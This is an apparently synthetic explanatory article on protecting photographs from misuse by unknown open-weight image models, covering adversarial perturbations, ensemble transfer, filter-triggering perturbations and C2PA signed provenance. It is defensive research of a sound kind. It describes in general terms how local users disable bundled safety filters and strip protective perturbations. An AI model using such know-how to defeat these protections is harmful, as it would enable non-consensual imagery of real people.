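# Defending against misuse by unknown open-weight models: image perturbation, provenance and detection

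## The problem: a defender who cannot know which model will be used

Generative image models create or alter pictures from written instructions, and since 2022 the best of them have produced pictures that pass for photographs. Illustrators, advertisers and people retouching their own snapshots use them. Other people use them to forge pictures of someone they know or admire, including non-consensual intimate imagery, meaning sexual pictures of a real person made or shared without that person's consent. Researchers and companies have worked on three protections. One slightly changes a picture before its owner shares it, so that models edit it badly. Another attaches proof of where a picture came from. The third uses software to recognise synthetic pictures. All three are difficult because anyone can download a capable model and alter it, so the person who wants protection cannot tell which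 model a misuser will pick.

Suppose a woman posts a holiday photograph on a social network, and someone who knows her copies it to an anonymous message board and asks for a sexualised version. A stranger who has downloaded an image model edits the photograph at home and posts the result as a reply. In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) studied 3,661 threads, collected from late January to early March 2026, from a board that runs on such requests. They found that a single photograph is now enough to make these images, whereas an earlier method needed about twenty, and that more than half of the people targeted were not celebrities. Pictures of private individuals rarely left the thread where they first appeared, so the woman may never hear of the edited image.

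### Why a company's safeguards stop at the download

A company that runs an image model on its own computers sees every request, so it can refuse a prompt, check the picture before handing it over, keep a log and close an account. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) contrasts two releases from 2022. In one, OpenAI kept DALL-E 2 behind an online interface, filtered both prompts and outputs, required registration and suspended suspicious accounts. Researchers still got some explicit pictures past those filters, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anybody used DALL-E 2 at scale against particular individuals.

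Four months later the company Stability AI published the weights of its Stable Diffusion model. Weights, or parameters, are the numbers in a model that are set during training. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run and change because its weights are public. Stable Diffusion came with a licence, a user agreement and a filter for explicit content, but the filter ran on users' own machines, so they could disable it, and nobody could enforce the terms.

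Black Forest Labs (2026), which makes the FLUX image models, acknowledges that others can run its models without its oversight and that it cannot fully withdraw a model if someone finds a flaw after release. On an NVIDIA-hosted page for one of these models, the company describes filters on prompts, uploaded pictures and outputs, all of which work on its own online service. For people who download a model, the safeguards are mostly written rules. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 klein base 4B* model card prohibits non-consensual intimate imagery, but the model runs on a home graphics card. Some developers ask for contact details before a download. Mai, Heine and colleagues (2026) point out in *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* that this can record who obtained a model but does not limit what they do with it.

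A developer can also try to train the unwanted ability out of the weights before release, so there is no separate filter to remove. *Evaluation without Generation*, a 2026 paper on auditing models, calls this the main technique for making open-weight models safer and cites many studies that found weaknesses in it.

Misuse is not limited to downloaded models. In April 2026 a man in Ohio pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and to publishing forged intimate pictures. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Ohio reported in *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material* that he had more than 24 AI platforms and more than 100 web-based models on his phone. 404 Media reported that a court later sentenced him to 15 years in prison. Companies could, at least in principle, have filtered and logged his use of those models, but his victims were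 no better able to predict which one he would use.

Monitoring may also push determined people towards local models. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026) describes members of dark-web forums warning each other against cloud services for fear of being traced. These forums trade in child abuse material, so their members have more reason than most to hide, and casual misusers may behave differently.

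### Base models, fine-tuning and LoRAs

A base model is one that a developer trains from scratch, at great expense. Other people make variants of it by fine-tuning, which means training it a little further on a small set of examples until its output shifts towards them. The cheapest common method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It leaves the base model's weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones, which the user stores in a separate add-on file, also called a LoRA. Training one takes only a handful of pictures and an ordinary home computer.

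LoRAs have many legitimate uses, such as giving a model a house illustration style, but they can also make a general model specialise in one person's face. The files are small, run offline and are easy to share. Mai and colleagues cite a count of 35,000 variants on public sites that could produce non-consensual pictures of individuals. The model a misuser chooses may therefore be a well-known base model with an add-on that the defender has never seen.

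The model may also not exist yet. In September 2026 the Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen Image 2.1, which has 7 billion parameters. *Alibaba claims new Qwen Image 2.1 AI model beats Google Nano Banana* (Martindale, 2026) reported that it runs on a home graphics card. On 15 October Black Forest Labs released *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026), which has 5.6 billion parameters and a version that fits on cards with 8 gigabytes of memory. The release included a base model meant for fine-tuning, and outside software supported LoRA training from the first day. Someone who posted a photograph in August could not have tested a protection against either model.

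### How an editor changes a picture

Here, an editor is a generative model that changes an existing picture on instruction. Most current editors are latent diffusion models, which work in stages.

An encoder first compresses the picture into a much smaller grid of numbers, called the latent. In the first versions of Stable Diffusion, a picture of 512 by 512 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, shrinks from 786,432 numbers to 16,384. The latent keeps the layout and appearance of the scene and drops most of the fine detail.

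The editor then mixes the latent z with random noise n. The mixture at step t is zₜ = aₜ·z + bₜ·n, where aₜ gets smaller and bₜ larger as the noise increases. A second network, the denoiser, takes the noisy latent and the text instruction, estimates the noise and removes a little of it, repeating this over a number of steps. The instruction guides every step, so the final latent fits the text. The editor preserves the original either by adding only part of the noise, so that the outlines of the scene remain, or by giving the denoiser a clean copy of the original latent at every step. Finally, a decoder turns the finished latent back into pixels.

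Some newer editors process the input picture twice. According to NVIDIA's *qwen-image-edit* page, Alibaba's Qwen-Image-Edit uses an encoder to capture the picture's appearance and a separate model, which handles both language and images, to capture its meaning.

The denoiser comes in two main designs. The older one, the U-Net, shrinks the latent in stages to a coarse summary and then enlarges it again, with shortcuts that carry detail from the shrinking half to the enlarging half. The text enters through side connections at several of these stages. Stable Diffusion 1 and 2 and the later SDXL are U-Nets. The newer design, the diffusion transformer, cuts the latent into small patches and treats them as a sequence, much as a language model treats words, so each patch can draw on every other patch in each layer. In some versions, the words of the instruction join the same sequence. *Semantically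 Aligned Gradient-Driven Context-Preserving Image Editing* (2026) uses FLUX.1-dev, a diffusion transformer, and the survey *Instruction-based Image Editing* (2026) dates the move towards transformers from 2023.

The older models are still in use. Cui and colleagues attributed 42.4% of the fully synthetic images in their collection to Stable Diffusion and SDXL. A defender therefore has to consider both designs, and a small change to an image that disrupts one encoder and denoiser may not disrupt another pair.

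### The order of moves

*Purify Once, Edit Freely* (Zhao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the defender's position when the owner alters a picture x before sharing it. The owner publishes x + δ, where δ is a protective perturbation, a small computed change meant to make generative models fail on the picture. No pixel value may change by more than ε, the perturbation budget, for example 16 out of 255. To compute δ, the owner needs a model to work against, called the surrogate model. Zhao and colleagues give a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 as a typical choice.

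Only then does the other side move. It picks a processing step P, an editor E and an instruction y, and obtains

E(P(x + δ), y).

P may be a deliberate attempt to clean the picture, ordinary compression, or no change. The protection works if the result is clearly worse than E(x, y), the same editor's edit of the unprotected picture.

The owner cannot change an image's protection after releasing it, while anyone who wants to edit the image can try one editor after another until one works. The protection can also fail without bad intentions. Zhao and colleagues note that a person using an everyday editing tool may happen to pick one that differs from the surrogate, or one whose routine processing removes the perturbation.

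Zhao and colleagues designed this set-up to show protections failing, so it is fair to have some suspicion that it is too harsh on the defender. But their attacker has no access to the original picture or to the workings of the defence, and they say that they did not try to build the strongest possible attack. A better objection is that real misusers use popular, easy editors rather than searching through every one, and many will give up after a bad result. Kamachee and colleagues argue on similar grounds that friction reduces harm even where it cannot prevent it. How much this helps the defender depends on how concentrated misuse is in a few popular editors, which is an empirical question.

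### When a defender can act

The order in which the defender and attacker act affects each protection differently, because each works at a different time. A perturbation must be added before the image is shared, so it is fixed before anyone knows which model will edit the image.

Provenance is a record of where a file came from and how it was changed, starting when a camera captures a picture or a model generates one. A camera's signed record of a genuine photograph does not depend on which models exist, but marking generated pictures does, because somebody has to build the marking into each generator and users have to leave it in place.

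Detection comes last, once a picture is circulating. A detector may fail on images from a generator that was not represented in its training data, but its makers can retrain it when a new model appears. The owner of a photograph cannot update its protection in this way after publishing it. However, by the time a detector flags the stranger's picture of the woman on the message board, people have already seen it.

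### What it means for a protection to work

Two rates measure a detector's success. The true positive rate is the share of synthetic pictures that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of real pictures that it flags. Suppose that 100 pictures in a batch of 1,000 are synthetic, and that a detector flags 90 of them along with 45 of the 900 real ones. Its true positive rate is 90% and its false positive rate is 5%, but a third of its 135 flags are wrong. If only 10 of the 1,000 were synthetic, the same detector would raise about 9 correct flags and 50 wrong ones. When synthetic pictures are rare, most flags can therefore be wrong even if both rates are good.

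Detectors also miss some kinds of forgery more often than others. Cui and colleagues ran a commercial detector on the sexual images from the message board they studied, and it flagged 13,539. A second detector, which they trained to find photographs with only the clothing altered, flagged another 2,363 that the first had passed as real. If all of those flags were correct, the commercial detector caught at most 85% of the forgeries. It did worst on pictures that were mostly genuine, such as edited holiday photographs.

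A protection works if it holds against a model the defender never tested and its drawbacks are ones people will accept. Both conditions are hard to meet. In *Beyond User-Side Defenses*, Kang, Park and Ahn (2026) tried moving the burden of protection from the person in the picture to the developer. They trained part of Stable Diffusion 2.1 to spoil any picture carrying a certain perturbation. A simple version of this safeguard disappeared after one round of further training meant to remove it. A tougher version lasted through all 20 rounds they tried, but the model then reproduced unprotected pictures less faithfully, which would affect everyone who uses it. Its score fell from 30.9 to 25.7 decibels, or roughly three times as much squared error. Kang and colleagues describe the gain as a delay on one consumer graphics card, "not security".

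Other protections have drawbacks too, such as visible damage to a photograph or an accusation of forgery against an honest photographer. Supporters of perturbation think its drawbacks are worth accepting because it might stop a forgery from being made. Supporters of provenance would rather prove which images are genuine than look for fakes, and supporters of detection point out that it requires nothing from the photographer or the misuser. The three groups disagree about how many models misuse depends on, whether protection built on known models also works against unknown ones, who has to cooperate, and which harms each protection can stop.

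## The case for altering a picture before sharing it

Perturbation is the only one of the three protections that could stop an editing model from producing a convincing forgery. *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing* (Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues, 2023) proposed PhotoGuard, one of the first such methods for diffusion models, and argued that neither detection nor watermarking keeps anyone from manipulating a picture. *Towards Transferable Defense Against Malicious Image Edits* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) adds that detection only responds after the forger has acted. If the woman whose holiday photograph ended up on a message board had posted a well-protected copy, the stranger's edit would have come out distorted, and he might have had nothing to post.

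Supporters also like that people can alter their pictures at home without anyone's permission. They don't have to persuade a camera maker to sign their photographs or a developer to mark its model's output. Independent artists had a similar reason to want such a tool. *Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023) surveyed more than 1,100 artists about models that imitate individual styles. Over 95% posted their work online, and 53% of those expected to post less or remove work if they had not already done so. Lawsuits can take years and rulings are hard to enforce abroad, so artists had to choose between letting people copy their style and hiding the work that brings in customers. The *Glaze* software let them alter the files instead, which took about 7 minutes per picture on an ordinary processor, or just over one minute on a graphics card.

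Salman and colleagues concede that nobody can eliminate malicious editing, since a skilled person can forge a picture in Photoshop. Generative models removed the need for skill, and a perturbation is meant to bring back some of the effort that forgery used to take.

### Choosing the change

Developers train a diffusion model by adding noise to pictures and adjusting the model's weights until it estimates that noise well. The remaining error is the model's loss, which training makes small. Someone protecting a picture does the opposite. She leaves the weights alone and changes the picture until the loss is large. If L(x + δ) is the surrogate model's loss on the altered picture, her task is to

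maximise L(x + δ), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i.

With ε at 16 out of 255, no pixel value changes by more than about 6% of its range. But even a small picture has hundreds of thousands of values, and the program picks the direction of each change so that the effects add up. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. When Salman and colleagues added random noise of equal strength, the edits came out almost the same as with no noise.

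Some methods use a different loss, the distance between the model's result for the altered photograph and a chosen target, such as a plain grey picture. This is the same kind of problem with the sign reversed, since the program now minimises the loss.

The usual way to find δ is projected gradient descent. The gradient gives the direction and rate at which the loss changes when each pixel value rises slightly. Starting from the original picture, the program computes the gradient and moves every value by a small, fixed step in the direction that changes the loss as intended. If a value moves more than ε from its original, the program sets it back to that limit, a step called projection. The program then repeats the process with a new gradient, because the model responds differently to the changed picture. (Researchers use the word "descent" even when the program is increasing the loss.) Salman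 and colleagues took 200 steps of 2/255 each. A value could reach their limit of 16/255 after eight steps, so the remaining steps serve to correct values that had moved in the wrong direction.

The program needs the surrogate model's weights to compute a gradient, so open-weight release, which makes misuse hard to police, also lets a private person build this defence.

### Which part of the model to disturb

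The encoder takes the least computation to disrupt because it runs only once, before any denoising. PhotoGuard's encoder attack searches for a perturbation δ that makes the encoder turn the photograph into nearly the same latent as a grey picture, so the editor starts from an inaccurate representation of the scene. The editor still follows the written instruction. In one example, the photograph showed two men watching a tennis match and the instruction asked for a wedding. The edit had visible flaws, but both men wore wedding suits.

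PhotoGuard's second method, the diffusion attack, also covers the denoising steps. It compares the editor's finished picture with a target and traces the error back through those steps to the pixels. With this perturbation, the wedding suits disappeared too. Tracing the error through every step requires keeping all the intermediate results in memory, which was too much for a 40-gigabyte graphics card, so Salman and colleagues used only a few steps.

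They then compared edits of protected pictures with edits of the unprotected originals, using Stable Diffusion 1.5 and a similarity score on which 1 means identical. The average score over 60 edits was 0.75 for random noise, 0.58 for the encoder attack and 0.50 for the diffusion attack. For each picture, they searched for a random starting point that produced a realistic edit of the original, then reused it on the protected copy. This isolates the effect of the perturbation, but it does not measure how often other starting points would succeed, and a misuser can try as many as they like.

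Glaze also works on the encoder, but its target is an artist's style. Someone who wants to imitate an artist can fine-tune a public model on about 20 of the artist's works in under 20 minutes on a cheap graphics card. Shan and colleagues found that earlier perturbations wasted much of their budget on shifting objects and layout, which an imitator does not need. Glaze therefore first uses a generative model to repaint the work in another style, for example as an oil painting by Van Gogh. It then looks for a δ that moves the latent of the original towards the latent of the repainted version:

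minimise the distance between Φ(x + δ) and Φ(Ω(x, T)).

Here Φ is the encoder and Ω(x, T) is the work repainted in style T. The original and the repainted version show the same scene, so they differ mostly in style. A model trained on the altered files learns to connect the artist's name with the wrong style. Glaze limits the alteration using a measure of how different two pictures look to people, rather than a fixed limit per pixel. When the imitator and the artist used the same encoder, artists rated the protection successful for 94% of imitations of current artists' work, compared with 5% without it, and 92% of the artists thought the changes were small enough not to spoil the art.

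The choice between encoder and denoiser depends partly on how the imitator works. *Mist* (Liang and Wu, 2023) tested perturbations, mostly on Van Gogh's paintings, against two common techniques: textual inversion, which learns a new "word" for the subject without changing the model's weights, and DreamBooth, which fine-tunes the model. Without protection, about 90% of the pictures generated with each technique resembled the originals.

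| Perturbation aimed at | Textual inversion | DreamBooth |
|---|---|---|
| Denoiser | 2% | 38% |
| Encoder | 4% | 26% |
| Both (default mixture) | 22% | 10% |

Mist uses a weighted sum of the two losses. As the table shows, the default mixture was the best of the three against DreamBooth and the worst against textual inversion, and Liang and Wu suspect that the two aims partly interfere. They think the encoder is a useful target because DreamBooth changes the denoiser but usually leaves the encoder alone, since retraining it could degrade the whole model. A perturbation against the encoder might therefore keep some of its strength on the many unknown models fine-tuned from one base model, but this advantage would not extend to a new base model with its own encoder.

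*DiffusionGuard* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2025) presents a perturbation for inpainting, in which the user marks an area to keep and the model redraws the rest. A forger might keep a politician's face and build an arrest scene around it. Only the part of δ inside the kept area reaches the model. Choi and colleagues noticed that inpainting models produce fine facial detail at the first denoising step, whereas ordinary diffusion models begin with rough outlines. They therefore compute δ to distort only the first noise estimate, which takes far less computation than tracing errors through many steps. They also vary the edge of the marked area at random, because the forger will not draw it exactly as the owner expected. DiffusionGuard lowered a score for how well the edit followed the instruction from 24.4 to 19.0 when the forger's area matched the owner's, and from 24.3 to 21.8 on four other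 areas drawn around the same subject. PhotoGuard's scores were 21.2 and 23.3. Even when the forger uses the model the owner prepared for, a small change in the marked area can remove more than half of the effect.

### Spoiling the training

Fine-tuning poses a harder problem, because the model that will make the forgery comes into existence only after someone has trained it on the altered pictures. Le, Phung and colleagues (2023), in *Anti-DreamBooth*, wrote this as two problems, one inside the other. The misuser picks the weights θ* that fit the altered photographs best, and the owner picks δ so that those weights do badly on the real person:

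maximise L(θ*; x) over δ, where θ* minimises the training loss on x + δ.

Solving this exactly would mean repeating the misuser's whole training run for every small adjustment to δ, so Le and colleagues alternate between the two problems. They briefly train a copy of the surrogate on clean photographs of the person and use that copy to improve δ by projected gradient descent. They then train the surrogate itself on the altered photographs, as the misuser would, and repeat both steps.

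Le and colleagues tested this on celebrity photographs, with four pictures of each person for training. In one collection, protection raised the share of generated pictures with no detectable face from 7% to 63%. Forty people also judged sets of six generated pictures, and on average they rated 4.7 of the six as good quality without protection and 0.4 with it. A larger ε protected better but damaged the photograph more. When ε was raised from the smallest setting to one 15 times as large, the share without a detectable face rose from 8% to 80%, while the protected photograph's fidelity to the original dropped from 48.7 to 26.0 decibels, a change that viewers would notice.

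All of this assumes that every photograph the misuser has is protected. When two of the four training pictures were unprotected, the share of generated pictures without a detectable face fell to 29%. With three unprotected pictures it was 8%, about the same as with no protection. A misuser can probably find unprotected pictures of anyone who has posted photographs for years. Le and colleagues suggest that social networks could protect everybody's pictures, with support from lawmakers, but the protection would then depend on others besides the owner.

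Newer tools may also copy a face from reference pictures without any training. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *No Way To Steal My Face* that defences designed against fine-tuning struggle with these methods.

### Computing against several models at once

An owner who does not know which model a misuser will choose can hedge by using several surrogates. If L₁ to L_K are the losses of K known models, an ensemble perturbation solves one of two problems:

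maximise L₁(x + δ) + … + L_K(x + δ), or

maximise the smallest of L₁(x + δ), …, L_K(x + δ).

The sum measures total damage, so optimising it may neglect one model if the others are easier to disturb. The worst-case version focuses on the model that is hardest to disturb. In both cases the owner hopes that δ will also work on a model outside the ensemble (cross-model transfer).

A small example shows when this hope is reasonable. Suppose a picture has four pixels, each of which may change by at most ε = 1, and a model's loss changes in proportion to the change in each pixel. Each model then has four sensitivities, one per pixel, which give the increase in its loss when that pixel rises by 1. The owner knows model A, with sensitivities (3, −1, 2, 1), and model B, with (1, 2, 2, −1). The misuser will choose model C, with (−1, 1, 2, 1), which the owner has never seen.

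To do the most damage to A, the owner raises each pixel with a positive sensitivity and lowers the one with a negative sensitivity, so δ = (1, −1, 1, 1). The effect on A is 3 + 1 + 2 + 1 = 7. On B it is 1 − 2 + 2 − 1 = 0, and on C it is −1 − 1 + 2 + 1 = 1. For the ensemble, she adds the lists for A and B and gets (4, 1, 4, 0). She raises the first three pixels and leaves the fourth unchanged because it makes no difference to the sum.

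| The owner optimises for | δ | Effect on A | Effect on B | Effect on C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | (1, −1, 1, 1) | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| The sum of A and B | (1, 1, 1, 0) | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| The worse of A and B | (1, 1, 1, ½) | 4.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| C itself | (−1, 1, 1, 1) | −1 | 2 | 5 |

Adding B to the calculation doubles the effect on C from 1 to 2, still well short of the 5 the owner could have reached if she had known about C. It also reduces the effect on A from 7 to 4. The gain on C comes from the second pixel, where B and C are sensitive in the same direction and A is not. The third pixel helps against all three models. On the first pixel, A and B are sensitive in the same direction and C in the opposite one, so the ensemble pushes that pixel the wrong way for C. An ensemble helps against an unseen model only to the extent that the model shares weaknesses with those in the ensemble.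 The last row also shows that a perturbation that works very well on one model can slightly reduce the loss of another.

Real models respond in more complicated ways than this, but the trade-off still applies because all the surrogates have to share the same ε. Le and colleagues built an ensemble from Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5 and 2.1, using the models in turn because all three together needed too much memory. The ensemble improved results on version 2.0, which they had excluded, but all four versions belong to one family and probably share many weaknesses.

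Salman and colleagues warned that no perturbation would transfer perfectly and that theirs might fail on future models. They asked developers to train each new model so that the old perturbations still disrupted it, and to offer the public a service for adding them. Kang and colleagues' safeguard for Stable Diffusion follows the same idea. Perturbation was attractive because it did not need developers' cooperation, and this proposal gives up that advantage. Most later researchers have instead looked for better ways to disrupt models whose developers have not cooperated.

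### Looking for weaknesses that models share

Liu, Fan and colleagues (2023) extended the work on fine-tuning in *MetaCloak*. They argued that a perturbation computed by following one surrogate through its training fits that training run too closely. Their method keeps a pool of surrogates at different stages of fine-tuning, trains each one a few steps ahead to see how the current δ would affect it, and then adjusts δ to work across the pool. It also applies random changes such as blurring to the pictures along the way, so that δ does not depend on exact pixel values. The pool prepares the picture for many possible training runs, but how well it prepares the picture for a different design of model depends on which models are in the pool.

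Zhang and colleagues' method, TDAE, looks for a δ that is more likely to work on similar models too. The loss can be pictured as a landscape in which each position is a possible δ and the height is the damage to the editor. Projected gradient descent may stop on a sharp peak, where a small move in any direction brings a steep drop. A similar model has a similar landscape with the peaks in slightly different places, so the same δ could do much less damage to it. This shift matters less on a broad plateau, so TDAE checks how quickly the loss changes a short distance from the current δ and favors places where it changes little. Zhang and colleagues took the idea from research on fooling image classifiers.

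TDAE also varies the text instruction. It periodically searches for the version that best overcomes the protection, so that the edit comes out almost as it would on the original photograph, and then improves δ against that version. Zhang and colleagues expect this variety to make δ rely on a broader set of features, some of which an unknown model will share. That is plausible for related models. A plateau does not help when a change has to go in the opposite direction to work on an unknown model, as with the first pixel for C in the example.

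*UniDef* (2026) starts from the premise that diffusion models differ in how they remove noise at any one step, but all move towards the same broad range of natural pictures over a complete run. A perturbation that disturbs a single step may exploit a quirk of one model, so UniDef tries to push the whole run away from natural pictures, which should harm all the models. It also relies less on the exact gradient of its surrogate model. It estimates how the model responds by comparing its outputs for two slightly shifted versions of the noisy picture.

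The evidence for the shared goal is suggestive but narrow. The supplement to *UniDef* uses a standard measure of the distance between two sets of pictures to compare the output of Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 at different points in the run. The distance fell from 114 after a fifth of the steps to 66 at the end. For Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the editor InstructPix2Pix, it fell from 127 to 72. But InstructPix2Pix is a fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion, so these models would resemble each other anyway. The published algorithm also passes a gradient from a known surrogate model back to the pixels, so it still depends partly on that model. According to the supplement, the protection weakens when the edit is extremely subtle, because such an edit hardly changes the picture.

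### Hiding the change from clean-up

A perturbation also has to survive any compression or deliberate cleaning before the file reaches an editor. In *BlurGuard*, Kim, Nam and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers had focused too much on whether people can see the change and too little on whether software can detect it. Most variation in a natural photograph is gradual, as in a sky or a wall, and fine grain contributes much less. Perturbations made under a fixed limit on how much each pixel can change add an unusual amount of fine grain, which makes them easier for clean-up software to detect even when people can't see them.

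BlurGuard divides the picture into regions, such as a face and a background, and blurs the perturbation by a different amount in each. It adjusts the blur until the mixture of coarse and fine variation is close to that of the original photograph. Kim and colleagues reason that an ideal clean-up tool would search near the published picture for the most natural-looking version. If the protected picture looks less natural than the original, the tool can get back to the original. BlurGuard can be added to other methods, and in the paper's tests it made their protection harder to remove.

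Another technique builds the perturbation into the numbers that a JPEG file stores. JPEG splits a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds the amount of each pattern. This rounding can erase a small change to the pixels. The technique changes the rounded amounts by at least one whole unit, so the change is more likely to survive when someone compresses the file again. It targets only the encoder, so it saves time and assumes nothing about the denoiser. Both techniques mainly help the perturbation survive processing, and neither makes an unknown editor more sensitive to the underlying δ.

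### Making the protection practical

A person with a thousand holiday photographs cannot wait several minutes for each one to be protected. Ozden, Kara and colleagues (2026), in *DiffVax*, note that computing each perturbation separately can take hours for a small batch, and train a network to produce the perturbations directly. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Image Immunization against Diffusion-based Image Editing via Semantic Injection*, compute a single perturbation for all pictures. Protecting a photograph then takes one addition per pixel value, which needs no graphics card.

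Lee and colleagues' method targets the connections that carry the text instruction into a U-Net. Training adjusts one shared perturbation, δ, on many pictures until those connections respond as if each picture showed a chosen subject, such as the footballer Ronaldo, and respond less to what the picture really shows. An editor that receives a protected photograph of a dog then works as though the dog were Ronaldo, and the result has little to do with the original. They report that the perturbation also carries over to other diffusion models. However, some diffusion transformers process text and picture together and do not have these connections in the same form, so the method may not work as well on them. And if everybody used the same pattern, a misuser would have only one pattern to learn to remove.

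Blocking every edit has a cost for the owner too, since she may want to change the background of her own photograph. Shen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *TarPro*, try to block only harmful edits. They observe that a harmful instruction often consists of a harmless request with a harmful addition, such as a request for sexual content. If E(x, y) is the editor's result for picture x and instruction y, their method makes two differences as small as possible:

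- between E(x + δ, harmless + harmful) and E(x, harmless), so that the editor drops the harmful part;
- between E(x + δ, harmless) and E(x, harmless), so that ordinary edits still work.

A trained network produces δ, with a budget of 8 out of 255, half of PhotoGuard's. Shen and colleagues trained it on 10 harmless and 30 harmful instructions per picture and tested it on others. Training requires access to the editor's weights, and somebody has to decide in advance which edits are harmful. Their categories are nudity, violence and gore, so an instruction to put the woman in the photograph into a fake arrest scene might contain nothing the network had learned to block.

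### Setting off an editor's own filter

Commercial editors are especially difficult for this approach, because a picture's owner cannot see their weights and may not even know their design. *MIRAGE* (Nasery, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) targets the filter in front of the generative model instead of the model itself. The large commercial services use this filter to check an uploaded picture before editing it. If the filter flags the picture as breaking the rules, the service refuses to edit it, whatever the instruction. MIRAGE alters a harmless photograph so that the filter wrongly flags it.

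Nasery and colleagues took the categories of forbidden content from the published terms of OpenAI, Google and xAI. Their program computes a perturbation δ that moves the photograph closer to those categories in the internal representations of several open models, some that link pictures with text and some that judge whether content is acceptable. It does this for the whole picture and for smaller patches. The companies' filters are secret, so the method depends on δ transferring to them from the open models. However, perturbations that fool yes-or-no classifiers like these filters transfer more readily than those that disrupt a generator. The three companies' image editors refused more than 88% of the protected pictures.

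This mechanism has nothing to act on in a downloaded model with no filter. The perturbation is not designed to disturb the encoder or the denoiser, so any effect on the edit itself would be accidental. Even if a developer ships a filter with the weights, users can turn it off, as they could with Stable Diffusion's. Nasery and colleagues count a misuser who edits on his own computer among their stronger opponents and say that complete protection against such people is an open problem. They focus on commercial services because those produce better pictures and because, in their view, PhotoGuard and similar methods already work well on open-weight editors. The second reason holds only when the picture's owner knows which open-weight editor the misuser will choose. The difference in picture quality may not deter misusers either, since many of the forgeries that Cui and colleagues collected came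 from Stable Diffusion and SDXL, so a good number of misusers seem satisfied with older open-weight models.

MIRAGE could also cause trouble for the person it protects, because a social network that checks uploads with similar software might mistake her holiday photograph for forbidden material and remove it. She could try to combine MIRAGE with a perturbation against open-weight editors, but both would have to fit within the same ε, and each would probably lose some strength, as A's did in the four-pixel example.

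## The case for signed provenance

With signed provenance, a camera or publisher signs the genuine photograph, and anyone who receives a copy can check whether it still matches the signed original. Unlike a perturbation, this method does not have to work on the misuser's model. Even a flawless forgery from an unknown model will not carry the camera's signature, because the forger does not have the camera's secret key.

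Ibrahim (2026), an executive at Truepic, which sells authentication technology, said in October that he would rather have people authenticate pictures when they take them. In *Image Authentication Should be a Condition of AI Decisions*, he points out that some generators now mark their output, but forgers can use models that leave no mark. He also cites a survey of insurers in which 99% had come across manipulated or AI-altered documents and only 32% felt very confident about detecting deepfakes. Authenticating pictures when they are taken would also help against forgeries made without AI, such as a real photograph with a false date or place.

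In a longer study, *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Microsoft researchers Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view. They expect synthetic media to eventually outnumber authentic media, and they want the industry to put more effort into certifying what is real. Microsoft and Truepic both helped found the body that writes the main standard, so neither is neutral, but readers can check the argument against how the standard works.

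### What a Content Credential contains

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) began in 2021. Its records are known publicly as Content Credentials. The standard combines two established cryptographic tools, hashes and digital signatures.

A hash function, H, turns a file of any length into a short number. The same file always gives the same number, and changing a single pixel gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. A digital signature uses a private key, which the signer keeps secret, and a public key, which the signer publishes. Only the private key can produce the signature for a given message, but anyone can check the signature with the public key.

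A camera or program makes a credential in four steps:

1. It writes a set of statements about the picture, called assertions, A₁ to Aₖ. They may cover the camera model, the place, the edits or the use of AI. According to C2PA (2025), the standard defines 20 kinds of assertion and requires two of them. One lists the actions that produced the picture, such as "created" or "edited". The other, the hard binding, contains the picture's hash, h = H(picture).
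2. It hashes each assertion and collects the results in a claim, C = (H(A₁), …, H(Aₖ)).
3. It signs the claim with its private key, s = Sign(C).
4. It packs the assertions, the claim and the signature into one unit, the manifest, and usually embeds this in the picture file.

The software that checks a picture, called a validator, hashes the picture and compares the result with h, hashes each assertion and compares the results with the claim, and then checks s with the public key. If a forger changes the picture, the first check fails. If the forger also rewrites h to match, the second check fails, and if the forger rewrites the claim as well, the third fails. None of these checks involves a generative model, so it makes no difference which model the forger used or when it came out.

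### Who may sign

Anyone can create a pair of keys, so a correct signature means little until the reader knows whose key made it. C2PA uses the type of certificate that web browsers use to check a site's identity. A certification authority examines an applicant and issues a certificate that ties a public key to a named product. C2PA publishes a trust list of the authorities it accepts. It also runs a conformance programme in which makers of cameras and software sign a legal agreement and provide evidence that their products follow the standard and protect their keys. The certificate records a security level, so a validator can tell well-protected products from weaker ones.

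Only hardware and software can now sign a manifest, according to the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC, 2026), which sets technical standards for news organisations. A publisher that wants its name in the manifest adds an identity assertion, an extension from a separate group, and signs it with a second certificate. The IPTC keeps a list of verified news publishers for this purpose, and confirms that an organisation publishes news but does not judge whether the news is true.

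Certificates often expire long before people stop looking at a photograph, so the signer can obtain a time-stamp from an independent authority to show that the manifest existed while the certificate was valid. A camera without an internet connection cannot do this immediately, but other software can add the time-stamp later, before the certificate expires.

### One news photograph, from camera to reader

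Suppose a photojournalist covers a flood with a camera that supports the standard. When she takes a picture, the camera writes a manifest containing details about the camera, a thumbnail, the picture's hash and perhaps the location. It then signs the manifest with its key.

She crops and brightens the photograph in an editing program that also supports the standard. These edits change the pixels, so the camera's hash no longer matches. The program therefore checks the camera's manifest while it still has the original picture. It then writes a second manifest that contains a new hash, lists the two edits, names the original as an "ingredient" and records that the original passed its check. The camera's manifest stays in the file, but as C2PA explains, nobody can repeat that check later, because the file no longer contains the original pixels. The reader therefore has to trust the program's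 record of the result.

The newspaper's publishing system adds a third manifest and the newspaper's identity. Websites usually make several sizes of each photograph, and the IPTC advises publishers to sign every size because resizing changes the hash.

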